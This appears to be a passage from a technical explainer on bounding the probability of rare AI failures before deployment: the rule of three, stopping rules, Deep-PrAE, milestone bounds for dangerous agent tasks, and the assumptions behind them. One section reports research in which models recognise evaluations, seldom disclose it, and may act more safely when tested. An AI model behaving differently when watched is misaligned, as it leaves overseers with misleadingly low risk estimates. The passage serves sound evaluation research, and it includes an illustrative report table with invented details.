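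The rule about openings holds exactly for a test based on banned words. It can fail with a judge that reads the whole answer, because an answer may describe a scam and then explain how to avoid it.

### Plain sampling and the rule of three

Suppose evaluators fix a list of known modes and then take n independent draws from the deployment distribution. If all other failures have a combined probability u, the chance of seeing none of them is (1 − u)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

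u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If the sample contains no failure outside the list, those failures have a probability of at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is the *rule of three*. For example, *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports no failures in 604 runs of a system that turns plain text into engineering models. That puts the failure rate below about 0.5%, but only for the mixture of prompts and models tested.

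Adding the probability of the known modes gives an upper bound on the total. The table uses an assumed combined probability of one in ten million for the known modes.

| Draws with no other failure | Bound on other failures | Bound on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 × 10^-5 | 3.01 × 10^-5 |
| 1 million | 3 × 10^-6 | 3.1 × 10^-6 |
| 30 million | 1 × 10^-7 | 2 × 10^-7 |

After 100,000 draws, the bound on the total failure probability is about 300 times the probability of the known modes, and is almost the same as it would be without the search. Lowering the bound on other failures to one in ten million takes about 30 million draws.

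The list of known modes matters more when those modes are common. If known modes together cause failures in one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 100,000 will contain about 100 such failures. If every failure found belongs to a known mode, the upper bound on the rate of other failures is still 3 in 100,000.

Evaluators must finalize the list before drawing the sample. If they could add failures after seeing them, the count of failures outside the list would always be zero. One failure outside the list raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

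The Good–Turing estimate can't replace this bound, because its estimate for failures outside the list is zero whenever the sample contains none, whether n is 100 or 100 million.

### Stopping when the bound is low enough

In practice, evaluators may add each new failure to the list as they go and stop when the recent results look good. This invalidates the 3/n bound, because it gives them many chances to stop after a lucky streak. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive a bound that holds whenever the evaluators stop. To test whether the next draw still has a probability of at least u of showing a new kind of failure, they start with the number 1 and multiply it after each draw by

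1 + λ(u − new)

Here new is 1 if the draw shows a kind of failure not seen before and 0 otherwise, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. While the true probability is u or more, the product doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Once it reaches 20, the evaluators can rule out u. Their upper bound is the largest value of u they can't yet rule out.

If λ = 1 and no draw reveals a new kind of failure, the product reaches 20 after about 3/u draws, which matches the rule of three. The full method averages over many values of λ and starting points because early draws often reveal many new kinds of failure.

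Li and colleagues tested the method by sampling from about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures fell into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 draws on average to show that the probability of a new kind was below 10%. Thirty draws would have been enough under the rule of three if nothing new had appeared.

The method also works if some draws come from a search, as long as the evaluators know the importance weights and no weight exceeds some limit B. They multiply each new failure by its weight and keep λ at or below 1/B. If half the draws come from real use and half from a search, B is 2, and ruling out u takes about 6/u draws with no new failures. About 3/u of these come from real use, the same number needed without a search. Search draws that find nothing therefore don't tighten the bound, and the search helps only when it finds a new mode, which the evaluators then add to the known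 list.

### Learning a region that contains every failure

Another way to get an upper bound is to prove that some inputs are safe and count all the rest as failures. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this, Deep-PrAE, in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. It requires a known input distribution and a property called *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that if an input causes a failure, so does any input that is at least as extreme in every coordinate. So if a tested input is harmless, the whole box of inputs that are no more extreme in any coordinate is harmless too.

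The drone that crashes if x1 ≥ 3 or x2 ≥ 3.5 has this property, since increasing either disturbance never prevents a crash. Suppose a simulation at (2.9, 3.4) ends safely. Every case with x1 ≤ 2.9 and x2 ≤ 3.4 must then be safe. All other cases have a total probability of 0.0022, so the failure probability is at most 0.0022, a bound only 39% above the true value of 0.00158.

If the only safe test were at (2.9, 0), the bound would be about 50%, because positive sensor errors would be untested. Poor exploration therefore loosens this bound, whereas it makes an importance sampling estimate too low.

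Deep-PrAE has four steps:

1. Run any search, label each tested input as a failure or harmless, and draw the boxes that the harmless ones clear.
2. Train a neural network to predict failure. Choose the highest threshold at which every input the network classifies as safe lies inside the boxes.
3. Find all the dominating points of the region that the network classifies as failing.
4. Build a mixture proposal from these points and estimate the probability of that region.

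The classifier may label a safe input as a failure, but never the reverse, so the learned region contains every real failure. Step 3 is possible because the evaluators know the network's weights, even if they know nothing about the system under test. A solver can therefore prove that no dominating point of the learned region is missing.

The boxes alone would give a valid bound, but their combined edge is a staircase with many corners. In a two-dimensional illustration, the boxes produced 64 dominating points and the network's smoother region produced two.

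Arief and colleagues call the guarantee a *relaxed efficiency certificate*:

P(estimate < (1 − ε) × true probability) ≤ δ

The number of draws needed grows only polynomially in the logarithm of 1/(true probability). The certificate limits how far the estimate can fall below the true probability, but not how far it can rise above it. How tight the estimate is depends on the first search, and a tight estimate is harder to get with more inputs. In the theorem on tightness, one error term shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) for n samples in the first search and d inputs. With 15 inputs, halving that term would take about 33,000 times as many samples.

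Deep-PrAE can correct for a poor first search. In the two-input problem that the single-Gaussian cross-entropy method got wrong, Deep-PrAE started from that method's samples. The true probability still fell between its upper and lower bounds at every setting, including one where it was 4.1 × 10^-24.

The driving test, now five years old, simulated one car following another for 60 seconds. A standard formula controlled the car behind, and 15 random inputs determined the acceleration of the car in front. The learned region had 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 for the boxes alone. Deep-PrAE needed about 1,000 simulations and 400 seconds to check whether the crash probability was below 10^-8, while plain sampling would have taken an estimated 3.7 months.

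This test is weaker evidence than the first because nobody knew the true crash probability. Arief and colleagues also describe the driving problem as only close to monotone, so the certificate didn't strictly apply.

### Monotonicity in language models

Language models roughly satisfy a similar rule to monotonicity, which is that an answer with a harmful opening is harmful however it continues. So if a whole answer is harmless, every opening of it is harmless too. But a harmless answer clears only its own openings, and an answer that differs by one word could still be harmful. The drone's safe simulation at (2.9, 3.4) cleared 99.8% of the probability, while one harmless page of text may clear less than a billionth of it.

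Very short answers are an exception. If a model must reply with one word from a fixed list, evaluators can check the most likely words and add up the probabilities of the harmless ones. The remaining probability is an upper bound on the chance of failure for that prompt.

Prompts have no obvious order of this kind. The glitch token "fortawesome" causes an error and "fort awesome" doesn't, but neither is more extreme. For tasks that aren't monotone, Arief and colleagues suggest training a network to map inputs into a space where failures are monotone. The guarantee would then require proof that the mapping works for every input, including those in failure modes nobody has found.

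### Using knowledge of how failure can happen

Knowing how a system works can also show where failures can't occur. Suppose an agent needs a person's approval to delete data, and people give it in one session in 100,000. If nothing can bypass the approval check, the agent can delete data in at most one session in 100,000, whatever its prompts contain.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, derive bounds for dangerous tasks in which an agent must pass k milestones in order. Here, the failure event is the agent completing the task. Evaluators start the agent just before each milestone and record whether it passes. Let p_i be its probability of passing milestone i. If every unsuccessful attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, its probability of completing the task within B attempts at individual milestones is at most

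(B − k + 1) × p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_k

Suppose the agent attempts each of four milestones ten times and never passes. With 97.5% confidence, the product of the four pass probabilities is at most 0.088^4, or about 0.00006. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would give an upper bound of 0.088 on the probability of success per attempt, which is about 1,500 times higher.

The milestone results support the claim that the probability of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after an unsuccessful attempt, they support that claim for only 10 attempts.

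The bound assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone, and that its chance of passing one in use never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever happened earlier. The test doesn't check either assumption. If one hidden circumstance lets the agent pass two milestones in the same 1% of cases, its chance of passing both is 1%, rather than the 0.01% you get by multiplying the two chances. A shortcut around the milestones would be a missed failure mode, so the bound still depends on knowing every route to failure.

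### What the upper bounds assume

Upper bounds on failure in use assume that the evaluators know the deployment distribution, that the failure test is correct, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Drawing more samples doesn't make any of these assumptions more likely to be true.

The way people use a model changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more within a single model's deployment than between one deployment and the next. For GPT-5.4, they estimate that even a perfect copy of the production environment would have left errors of up to about 2.5-fold. That figure covers known kinds of misbehaviour, but a new tool could create failures that no earlier conversation would trigger.

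For an upper bound, the judge's most serious errors are missed failures. If it catches 80% of every kind of failure, finding none in n draws gives a bound of about 3.75/n instead of 3/n. If it never recognizes one kind, the sample provides no bound on that kind. People can check random answers that the judge passed, but finding no failures in 5,000 of them only shows that the judge misses failures in at most about 6 answers in 10,000, so a bound of 3 in 100,000 still relies on the judge.

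Models can often recognize tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. Models that recognize a test don't necessarily mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a review by the think tank IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

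It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous tasks. The tasks that aroused suspicion may also have differed in other ways. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. It also cites evidence that models can behave more safely in tests without mentioning the test.

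In the worst case, a model never fails when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of test conversations, its measured failure rate will be a tenth of its rate on the ones it doesn't recognize, and a bound based on the tests could be ten times too low. Replayed conversations reduce this risk. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It labeled replayed conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

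### A model report

The table uses invented details to show how evaluators could report a search. The search draws prompts from logged conversations and varies only the answers, so the evaluators can compute the importance weights.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target and failure test | One fixed version of an assistant. A failure is an answer that reveals a password. A judge flags answers, and people confirm them. |
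| Deployment distribution | Last month's conversations, excluding those with attachments |
| Budget | 2 million search attempts, then 100,000 plain draws |
| Attackers | Three altered copies of the model, one with a different objective, and 200 hours of human testing |
| Modes found | Four, grouped by cause under a rule fixed in advance. Their estimated total probability is 1.0 × 10^-7, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.2 × 10^-7. |
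| Checks run | Four times the budget with new seeds found no new mode. The human testers found one, which is among the four. The search found 12 of 20 planted modes (95% interval for recall: 0.36 to 0.81). |
| Plain sample | No failure outside the four modes, which the evaluators listed before sampling |
| Lower bound | 0.8 × 10^-7, with 97.5% confidence |
| Upper bound | 3.7 × 10^-5, with 95% confidence |
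| Assumptions | Use stays as it was last month, the judge misses no kind of failure, and the model treats replayed conversations like real ones. People checked 5,000 unflagged answers and found no missed failures. |

The upper bound is slightly higher than 3 in 100,000 because it combines two limits, each of which could be wrong. Giving each a 2.5% chance of error keeps the chance that at least one is wrong at or below 5%. This makes the limit for unlisted failures 3.7/n, and the limit for the known modes adds only 1.2 × 10^-7.

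The 10^-7 estimate covers only four modes, so the evaluators shouldn't report it as the total failure probability, even though its interval is narrow. Under the stated assumptions, the total could be 370 times higher. A million plain draws with no other failure would reduce the upper bound to about 3.8 × 10^-6, but another 2 million search attempts that found nothing new would leave the bound unchanged.
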